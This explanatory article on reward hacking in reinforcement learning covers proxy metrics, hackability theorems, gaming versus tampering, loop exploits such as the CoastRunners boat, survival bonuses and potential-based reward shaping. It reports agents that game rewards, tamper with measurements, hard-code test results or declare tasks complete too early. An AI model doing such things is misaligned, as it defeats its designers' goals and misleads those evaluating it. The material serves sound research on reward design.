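# Reward hacking through metric-channel incentives in reinforcement learning agents

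## Reward terms, the metrics behind them, and what counts as reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that it collects more reward the next time. Reward hacking occurs when the agent raises its reward in a way that fails to serve its designers' purpose or works against it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items and ignores the course. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, links the problem to Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a metric stops being a good one once people use it as a target.

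The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anything measures it. The proxy reward is the number that the training software computes and optimises instead. For all but the simplest tasks, designers compute it from several measurements, such as points, steps completed, tests passed or complaints avoided. Each measurement gives the agent a separate way to increase the reward, and some of those ways may be easier than doing the task.

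### What training does with a reward

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every situation, or state, it gives each available action a probability. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy leaves some of the choice to chance. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game or a single attempt at a programming problem. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

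G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100.

Most of the training discussed here uses policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy from sampled episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a standard version. The software runs an episode and calculates the return from each action onwards. It then subtracts a baseline, a learned prediction of the return from that state, and changes the action's probability in proportion to the difference, called the advantage. If the baseline is 5, a return of 8 gives an advantage of +3 and makes the action more likely, while a return of 3 makes it less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, replaces the learned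 baseline with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes the update as raising the probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering the probability of actions that lead to low ones. The update does not take the designer's intention into account, and the agent does not need to understand the scoring system. If a behaviour occurs once by accident and scores above the baseline, the update makes it slightly more likely in later episodes and strengthens it again each time it beats the baseline. The update cannot reinforce a loophole that the agent never stumbles on.

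### From an event to an update

Designers commonly write the reward at each step as a weighted sum:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Each m is a measured quantity, and each w is the weight that sets how much it counts towards the reward. *OVRL-V2* (2023), a paper on agents that must find the place where a photograph was taken, reproduces an example from earlier work. The agent gets a bonus for stopping close to the goal and another for stopping while facing the right way. It also gets reward for moving closer to the goal and, once near, for turning towards it, and it receives a small penalty on each step.

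Reward terms are the parts of a summed reward, also called reward components or, more loosely, proxies. "Metric channel", which is not an established term, means one measured quantity together with the sensor, parser or judge that produces it. The definition includes the source of the measurement because many of the faults occur there, and a formula shows only the symbol m.

In a hypothetical example of one channel, a kitchen robot's designers want the dishes done. They give it a reward of 1 for each clean plate that a camera detects arriving on the drying rack, and subtract 5 for each breakage and 0.01 for each time step.

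The plate channel starts with the event the designers chose to reward, which is a clean plate reaching the rack. That choice can already go wrong, because clean plates are only part of what they want. The robot earns nothing for scrubbing a greasy pan, so training gives it no reason to scrub one, and a better camera would not change that.

The camera then photographs the plates, and an image classifier decides which are clean. Both make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Random classifier errors raise and lower the reward for every behaviour alike, and they mostly cancel out over many episodes. But an error that the robot can cause by its own behaviour acts as a reward for that behaviour. For example, if the pictures never show the backs of plates, the robot can wash only the fronts in half the time and still receive the full reward. In a language-model agent,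 a parser often takes the camera's place and searches the model's text for a final answer. It may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format, or accept a text that offers several answers because one of them matches.

The software then turns the classifier's output into a score. A rule that rewards each plate *arriving* on the rack gives the reward again when the robot lifts a plate off and puts it back. If the rule instead rewards each plate *standing* on the rack, the robot receives the reward at every step for work it did once. Both rules look like "count the clean plates" to someone reading the specification quickly.

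The weights then set how much of one channel makes up for a loss in another, whether or not anyone thought of them that way. With a weight of 5 on broken plates and 1 on clean ones, reckless speed raises the total reward as long as the robot cleans more than five extra plates for each one it breaks. Weights also depend on units. Suppose an engineer rescales the plate score to a fraction of a twenty-plate rack but doesn't change the weights. Each plate is now worth 0.05 while the step penalty is still 0.01, so washing a plate that takes more than five steps lowers the total reward, and the robot may learn to stand still.

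Last, the software adds the channels together, computes the advantage and updates the policy. The update doesn't take into account where the reward came from, so three points from plates with dirty backs change the policy as much as three points from clean ones. In the simplest form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a lucky shortcut along with the sound reasoning around it.

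*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts known exploits by where they occur, and its categories fit this path fairly well. Some exploit surface features of the output that correlate with reward, such as length or politeness. Others exploit blind spots in the judge or reward model, or target the tools, logs and tests that people rely on to observe the agent. The survey also has a category for reasoning shortcuts, in which an answer scores well although the displayed working had little to do with reaching it. These shortcuts belong mainly to the first stage, because the designers reward the answer and the working is not part of the rewarded event.

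### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues were the first to formally study whether an imperfect proxy can be harmless. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has a strictly higher expected proxy return than π but a strictly lower expected true return. Here "expected" means the average over many episodes. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. The definition applies to a particular environment and a particular set of policies, and whether a proxy is unhackable depends largely on which policies are in the set.

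Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). If a proxy ignores differences in the rooms' values, whether it is hackable depends on how large those differences are. When the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. When the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (proxy 2, true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (proxy 1, true value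 3).

These cases are no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Under the first proxy, which ignores only the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has an expected proxy return of 0.9 and an expected true return of 1.9. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return by 0.1 while lowering the true return by 0.9.

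Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that it rates every policy the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. An agent can learn nothing from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is equivalent to the true reward for choosing between policies.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the rewards as weights. So each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is an even slope across that space. If one slope rises to the north and another to the north-east, most steps go up both or down both, but a step to the west-north-west goes up the first and down the second. Such a step exists whenever two slopes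 rise in different directions, even slightly different ones. Because a stochastic policy can change its probabilities by tiny amounts, some pair of policies will differ by such a step. The theorem needs no assumption about how the environment works.

If the agent can only choose from a finite set of policies, however, then for any true reward there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement of this result lacked a condition, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line, but this excludes only degenerate cases. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, because that set is finite.

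The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer's chosen proxy may still be unsafe. The proof also constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which the designer usually cannot write out. Skalse and colleagues show that the impossibility result still holds when policies are restricted to the nearly optimal ones or to the nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still allow small policy changes in every direction. For infinite policy sets that do not allow such changes, they give one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and one where it does not, and they leave the general case open.

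The theorem establishes that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and note that it counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is "hackable" if the robot could, by some elaborate course of action, solve climate change for no proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues also cite an earlier experimental study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The theorem does rule out certifying an imperfect proxy as safe for every policy an agent might adopt, so protection has to come from other measures, such as limiting the policies or how hard training optimises.

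*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tries to bring the definition of reward hacking closer to what people mean by the term. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that arise under this policy. For instance, average vehicle speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. This definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and uses the base policy's true reward as the threshold for hacking. Its drawback is that an agent that exploits a loophole but still slightly outperforms the base policy does not count.

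*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) keeps the older definition but applies it only to the policies that a single training run passes through. It considers training against a verifier, a program that checks an agent's output and returns a score. Suppose that early in training the verifier accepts 50 answers in 100, of which 5 are wrong, and that later it accepts 80, of which 30 are wrong. The wrong share of accepted answers has risen from 10% to 37.5%, but this run shows no reward hacking under that older, strict definition because correct answers have also risen, from 45 to 50. An engineer looking at those 30 wrong answers would probably still call it reward hacking, and would be right in the everyday sense of a higher proxy reward that fails the true objective.

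### Gaming a metric and tampering with a measurement

The kitchen robot could take clean plates from the cupboard and put them on the rack. This is gaming, because the camera works as designed and correctly detects clean plates arriving, and the flaw is in rewarding their arrival. The robot could instead tape a photograph of a full rack over the lens, which is tampering because it changes the measurement itself. Both are reward hacking because they raise the proxy reward and leave the dishes dirty.

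According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), gaming and tampering need different remedies. Better specification can in principle prevent gaming. For example, rewarding the agent for dirty plates that become clean stops the cupboard trick from working. But better specification does little against an agent that can interfere with the observations, the scoring code or the memory that holds the result. Preventing that requires secure software and hardware. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into interference with the reward function, such as rewriting the plate-counting program, and interference with the information that reaches it, such as the photograph over the lens.

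The line between tampering and exploiting a badly specified reward is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded it. The robot controlled what the camera could see without altering any equipment. They also observe that a reward function could, in principle, penalise every form of tampering if the effects showed up in the state of the environment. Tampering would then be another behaviour to which the designer had assigned the wrong reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, separates exploits of the training signal from cases in which an agent breaks the intended constraints of its environment, but describes its categories as somewhat overlapping.

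Papers also use these terms differently. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, classifies modifying tests as "evaluation gaming" and reserves "reward tampering" for changes to the code that computes the reward or the verdict. Under the definition of tampering as changing the measurement itself, an agent that rewrites the tests used to score it has also tampered. One paper may therefore report a low tampering rate and another a high one for the same behaviour.

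The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous about when the behaviour happens. *confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, points out that people use the term both for exploiting a flawed reward during training and for gaming a task, which a model can also do after training. According to the post, the first sense describes a relation between a model, the reward that trained it and the true reward, so nobody can diagnose it from the model's behaviour alone. For example, a coding model that hard-codes the expected test results for a customer has gamed the task, but determining whether a faulty training reward taught it to do so requires the training record.

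## Why the action that earns reward fastest wins

Many reward hacks arise when an agent must choose between a small reward it can collect repeatedly and a large one it can collect only once. The kitchen robot that keeps lifting a plate off the rack and putting it back faces this choice, because it earns a point each time and can earn no more once the dishes are finished. Training favours one behaviour or the other depending on how much each adds to the return, which in simple cases can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

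### The break-even prize

Suppose a behaviour earns a reward r every k steps and the agent can repeat it forever. The first reward arrives after k steps and adds rγᵏ to the return, the next adds rγ²ᵏ, and so on. The sum of this series is

value of looping = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

Finishing the task takes n steps, pays a prize P and ends the episode, so

value of finishing = Pγⁿ

Suppose an agent can either loop forever, earning a reward of 1 every 4 steps, or finish the task and earn a prize of 10 after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping is worth about 24.4 and finishing about 8.2. The prize would have to exceed about 29.8 for finishing to be worth more, though a designer might reasonably have expected ten times the small reward to be enough.

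The agent could also loop for a while and then finish. One more lap earns rγᵏ, which is 0.96 here, but delays the prize by four steps, which reduces its discounted value by Pγⁿ(1 − γᵏ), or 0.32. After the lap the agent is back where it started, so if one more lap increases the total return, every further lap does too. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the same break-even prize as before. If the prize is smaller than that and there is no time limit, the best policy is never to finish.

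The accrual rate is the average reward per step while the agent repeats a behaviour. It equals r/k, or 0.25 in the example. When γ is close to 1, the value of looping is roughly the accrual rate divided by 1 − γ, which gives 25 here, close to the exact 24.4.

Finishing earns reward faster than the loop while it lasts, at 10 points in 20 steps, or 0.5 per step. It loses because the agent earns nothing after the episode ends. If the return carried on into the next attempt, so that the agent could earn the 10 points every 20 steps, finishing would be worth 44.9 and would beat the loop. The reward rate that matters is therefore the one over the whole period the return covers, including any time after the task is done.

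### How discounting and time limits move the break-even point

The same loop and prize give very different results under different discount factors:

| Discount factor | Value of looping | Value of a prize of 10 | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 15.7 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 24.4 | 8.2 | 29.8 |
| 0.999 | 249.4 | 9.8 | 254.4 |

As γ approaches 1, the value of the loop grows without limit, while the prize can never be worth more than its face value. Lowering γ at first favors the prize, because it reduces the total value of the loop's many later rewards. Below about 0.95, lowering it further favors the loop, because the prize arrives later than the first lap's reward and is discounted more. The break-even prize never falls below 12.2, so in this example a prize of 10 is worth less than the loop at every discount factor.

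Distance matters even more. With γ at 0.99, a prize 1,000 steps away would have to exceed 560,000 to beat the same loop.

A time limit of T steps removes the reward the loop would have earned after step T. If T is a multiple of k, this multiplies the value of looping by 1 − γᵀ. With a limit of 20 steps, a prize of 5.4 is enough to make finishing at once better than looping throughout. With 100 steps, the prize needs to be 18.9, and with 1,000 steps the limit makes almost no difference.

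But an agent that can track how many steps remain earns more by looping until 20 steps are left and then finishing the task as late as possible. With a limit of 100 steps and a prize of 10 for finishing, this earns 17.1, compared with 15.5 for looping throughout and 8.2 for finishing at once.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small problem with the same structure. The agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent cannot learn if it cannot observe the remaining time. A simulated one-legged hopping robot given the remaining time as an additional input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

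A time limit also works only if the training software treats it as the end of the return. For tasks with no natural deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which adds the predicted value of the state where the episode was cut off. A hopping robot they trained this way on 200-step episodes could keep going for at least a million steps. Bootstrapping helps with hopping, but it would also restore the plate-lifting loop to its full value. An engineer who shortens episodes to discourage a loop should therefore check how the software handles the cut-off.

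### Loops that paid better than the task

The best-known case is the boat-racing agent in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had included the game in an internal benchmark and assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

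The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It turned in a large circle and timed its laps to knock them over just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

In the formula, the time the targets take to reappear limits how short k can be. The game sets that time, not the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the case, similarly note that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. Reading the rule "points for targets" would not have been enough to find the fault.

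Their collection has other examples in which agents pursued a renewable reward instead of the task. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, the designers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. This reward usually runs out, because an enemy can lose only so much health before it dies. But units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. Killing the units would have ended the reward, just as finishing the task ends it in the formula.

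In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing if they are rewarded only for winning. Researchers therefore usually train them on the game score, which also counts kills, gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters as they came. Even small rewards for kills were enough to favor this strategy, because the agents had almost no chance of winning the game.

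A programmer named Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. This got the agent out of the first room and into the starting town, where it stopped beside animated flowers and water. Each new arrangement of pixels earned a little more reward, which was easier to get than the reward for walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new so that the animations no longer earned any reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Raising the reward for the next town might also have worked, but only if it had exceeded all the reward the agent could get from the animations.

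Language models can get into the same kind of loop in text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training on a calculus problem with partial credit for intermediate steps, and notes that models often repeat early steps that earn credit. The reward subtracts 0.3 when a judge flags circular reasoning that never reaches the exact answer.

This penalty has two weak points. It is the same for one repetition as for twenty, so it deters looping only while the extra credit stays below 0.3. The total reward also cannot fall below zero, so an answer with 0.1 of partial credit can lose at most 0.1.

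### What a constant reward per step pays for

Designers often add a constant to the reward on every step. A positive constant, usually called a survival bonus, encourages a walking robot to stay upright, and a negative one encourages an agent to hurry. Over an episode of L steps, a constant c adds

c(1 − γᴸ) / (1 − γ)

to the return. If every episode has the same length, this adds the same amount to every policy and changes nothing. If the agent's behaviour affects the length, a positive constant pays for prolonging the episode and a negative one pays for ending it.

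The second effect can make failure the best option. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the prize of 10 is again 20 steps away with γ at 0.99. After discounting, the prize is worth 8.2 and the penalties total 18.2, so finishing scores −10. An agent that can end the episode at once, for example by driving off a cliff, scores about 0. Finishing is better than giving up only if the prize exceeds 22.3.

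Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both biases in a setting where nobody had chosen a constant. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. The first therefore contains a survival bonus and the second a penalty per step, whatever the expert was doing.

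They demonstrate the problem in an example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the backward move a reward of zero because the expert never makes it. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.

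With γ at 0.99, the expert's path returns 1.78 and the looping path returns 2.44, even though the discriminator scores every move correctly. The expert's path would return more only if the first move earned less than about 2% of what the final move earns, but it earns 63%.

Their experiments show that a constant positive reward can produce some of an agent's apparent skill. They froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that every move earned the same positive reward and the agent learned nothing about the expert. A simulated hopping robot trained on this reward still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because that benchmark largely rewards staying upright. With the same reward formula, a robot arm meant to reach for or push blocks as quickly as possible failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

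The problem remains even when the reward formula allows both signs. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues trace all of this to an unstated assumption that everything after the end of an episode has zero reward, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. They instead treat "the episode is over" as a state of its own and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from the expert's recordings. The agent then gets a high reward for ending where the expert also ended and a low reward for ending where the expert kept going. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks. The method requires an expert to copy, so a designer who writes the reward by hand still has to choose the reward for ending.

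Removing the constant can make learning worse. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, and tested all the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 was clearly best. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward and had great difficulty finding a gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. Robot designers still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system that trains robots from human motion, gives a constant reward on each step to discourage early termination.

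### Stopping early without a step penalty

Agents can also learn to stop too soon when there is no penalty for taking more steps. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a vision-language model to navigate a simulated app, with tasks such as getting from one numbered page to another. On each turn, the model could click on the screen or declare the task complete. The reward was 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra clicks.

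In one training run, the model began to choose "complete" too early and too often. Its output became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The paper attributes this to the combination of a reward concentrated on the final turn and an action that triggers that turn. The model can choose "complete" on any screen, whereas finding the right page can take seven correct clicks.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Under the paper's definition of the reward, stopping on the wrong page should earn nothing, so early stopping alone cannot account for the rise. Something in the scoring of the last turn must have given credit for these stops. The paper's separate single-turn training shows one way this can happen. There, "complete" automatically received full marks for click accuracy, and full marks for intent if the model's explanation mentioned the "target page". This is only a hint,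 because the multi-turn training officially used a different reward.

The researchers fixed the problem by limiting the available actions mostly to clicks, without changing the reward. In the new run, output length stayed stable while reward rose gradually. This change removes the shortcut, but it also gives the model less practice at judging when it has finished, which an agent working for a real user would need to do.

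### Whether an exploit is the optimum or only comes first

An exploit is optimal if no other behaviour earns a higher return under the proxy reward. It may instead be merely reachable, meaning the agent learns it first and gets stuck on it, although the intended behaviour would earn a higher return.

DeepMind (2020) says the reward for hitting targets changed the boat's optimal policy from racing to circling. It notes that rewards added to help learning can do this unless they are potential-based, a form that cancels out around any loop. OpenAI's scores show only that circling beats any normal completion of the course, so some other trick might score higher still. Even so, further training on the same score gives the agent no reason to go back to racing.

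Standing still is usually a local optimum, meaning that it earns more reward than any small variation on it but less than the best policy. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a simulated humanoid that earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen. By standing still for 1,000 steps, it collects almost 5,000 points, about twice the 2,500 that an earlier paper had used as its threshold for success. The training method kept finding such policies. Walking earns more, because a walker gets the same 5 points plus a reward for moving forward, and trained agents did pass 6,000. The paper calls the standing policies likely local optima.

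Some arithmetic shows why learning gets stuck. Let the bonus be c per step, let walking earn an extra v per step, and let a walker fall with probability p on each step, which ends the episode. Standing is worth c/(1 − γ) and walking is worth (c + v)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Walking is better only if

p < v(1 − γ) / (cγ)

With v at 1, γ at 0.99 and a bonus of 1, the agent earns more by walking than by standing still only if it falls less than about once in 99 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than about once in 495 steps. A beginner falls far more often than that, so training steers it towards standing still before it has learned to walk well enough to earn more by walking. This fits the results Reda and colleagues obtained with bonuses of 1 and 5, although their walkers' speeds and fall rates will not match these round numbers.

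The random-search researchers avoided the problem by subtracting the survival bonus during training and restoring it for evaluation. The same change would not have helped the boat, because circling also earned a higher score in evaluation.

Minecraft is a cleaner comparison, because the reward stayed the same and only the starting point differed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI researchers trained with rewards for obtaining items on the way to a diamond. The agent found that if it clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared without being made. The agent got the reward for the item but could not use it, so it never got the crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe. Over a whole episode, this earned much less reward than actually crafting the items.

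An agent that began training by imitating the first few minutes of human games did not fall into the trap. The researchers attribute this to the agent already knowing how to craft properly, which let it reach the larger rewards that depend on real items.

Better exploration can also uncover exploits that weaker agents miss. In one NetHack task, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but a stronger one succeeded 40% of the time by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made monsters change their appearance at random, and the software recorded a success when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The same loophole was there when the earlier methods were tried, so a training run in which a weak agent finds no exploit is poor evidence that a reward is safe.

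A designer can tell the two kinds apart by scoring both a good human demonstration and the exploit with the proxy reward. If the demonstration scores higher, the reward already favours the task, and a better starting policy or a temporary change to the bonus may be enough. If the exploit scores higher than anything the intended behaviour can achieve, more training will only entrench it, and the designer has to change the reward or the environment. Searching for high-reward loops before training can reveal exploits of this second kind, but it cannot reliably predict which behaviour the agent will learn first, because that also depends on the agent's starting skills and how it explores.

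## Rewards for progress and bonuses for each step

When an agent would rarely or never earn the final reward by chance, as in NetHack, designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can create new loops like the kitchen robot's plate-lifting.

In a classic case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle while driving it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the other half. If the reward were proportional to the metres gained, a circle 30 metres in radius would earn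 the reward for 60 metres of progress on every lap.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the fault in a simple example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of -1, except the last move, into the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns -1, so stepping forward and back again earns a total of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can always increase its total reward by repeating these two moves once more before it enters the goal.

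The obvious fix is to subtract 3 for every move away from the goal. Stepping forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added a reward for progress.

### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

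F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. In the kitchen, the potential Φ could be the number of clean plates on the rack. Without discounting, the agent then gains 1 for putting a plate on the rack and loses 1 for lifting it off, so repeatedly lifting a plate and putting it back earns nothing overall.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

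(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, and the sum collapses to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the episode's return. This amount is the same for every route from a given starting state, so shaping cannot make one route better than another.

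Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero. With discounting, a loop of k steps from s back to s adds γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is usually not zero. But the loop also delays the rest of the episode, whose shaping rewards then add −γᵏΦ(s) instead of −Φ(s). The total is therefore −Φ(s) with or without the loop.

This balance can be hard to see from a single step. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and an agent stands still at a distance of 10 with γ at 0.99. It earns a shaping reward of 0.1 on every step, which looks like a survival bonus. Over an endless episode, the discounted total of these rewards is 10. An agent that walks to the goal, where the potential is zero, collects the same discounted total, so it loses no shaping reward by moving.

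Ng and colleagues prove that, for any potential, the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. The proof Klassen gives starts from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting the state's potential, Φ(s), from both sides gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

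The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states. If there is no discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward. Ng and colleagues also prove that a shaping reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to be sure the reward is safe.

The potential does not have to be accurate. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential as its first estimate of each state's value. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, while a bad one gives it wrong estimates to unlearn. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. For a grid in which every step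 costs 1 and moves go astray one time in five, Ng and colleagues approximated this value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Because the shaping cancels, it also cannot add an objective that the original reward lacks. With the final potential at zero, the kitchen robot loses all its shaping credit for plates when the episode ends, so it still needs a separate reward for having washed them.

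### What breaks the guarantee

The cancellation fails if episodes can end in states with different potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so for any γ above about 0.1 it prefers the exit with no reward. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step does not help, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

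Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if only a time limit stopped it there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. But if the software bootstraps at the time limit, the return continues past the cut-off, so by the same algebra the engineer should leave the potential as it is.

Leaving out the discount factor also breaks the guarantee. Many designers reward the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose an agent stands beside the goal at a potential of 1, which drops to 0 when it finishes. Under the correct formula with γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.01 for each step it waits, and waiting forever adds up to a discounted loss of 1, the same shaping penalty as finishing. Under the plain change, the agent loses nothing by waiting, so if the reward for finishing is less than 1, it does best never to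 finish. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests shaping rewards written by language models, gives the missing discount correction as one reason its own rewards carry no guarantee.

A designer may revise the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training, relying on an earlier result that the guarantee survives such changes. The telescoping sum shows that the number added when the agent enters a state must equal the number subtracted when it leaves. If a language model rates the same state 0.8 on arrival and 0.5 on departure, the agent gains 0.3 without making progress, and it can collect this reward repeatedly if it can provoke such disagreements. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's rating from 0 to 1 as the potential,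 and warns that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based once more than about 1% of the ratings are malformed or out of range.

Bonuses for particular actions are not based on a potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training the software that directs language-model agents, shows formally that rewarding patterns of action can change the optimal policy. Its experiments reward only the quality of the final result. A bonus that the agent can earn only once, such as 5 points for picking up a key, cannot reward it for repeating a loop. But the bonus can still lead the agent to make a detour for the key when the door is already open, as long as the detour reduces its other rewards by less than 5 points.

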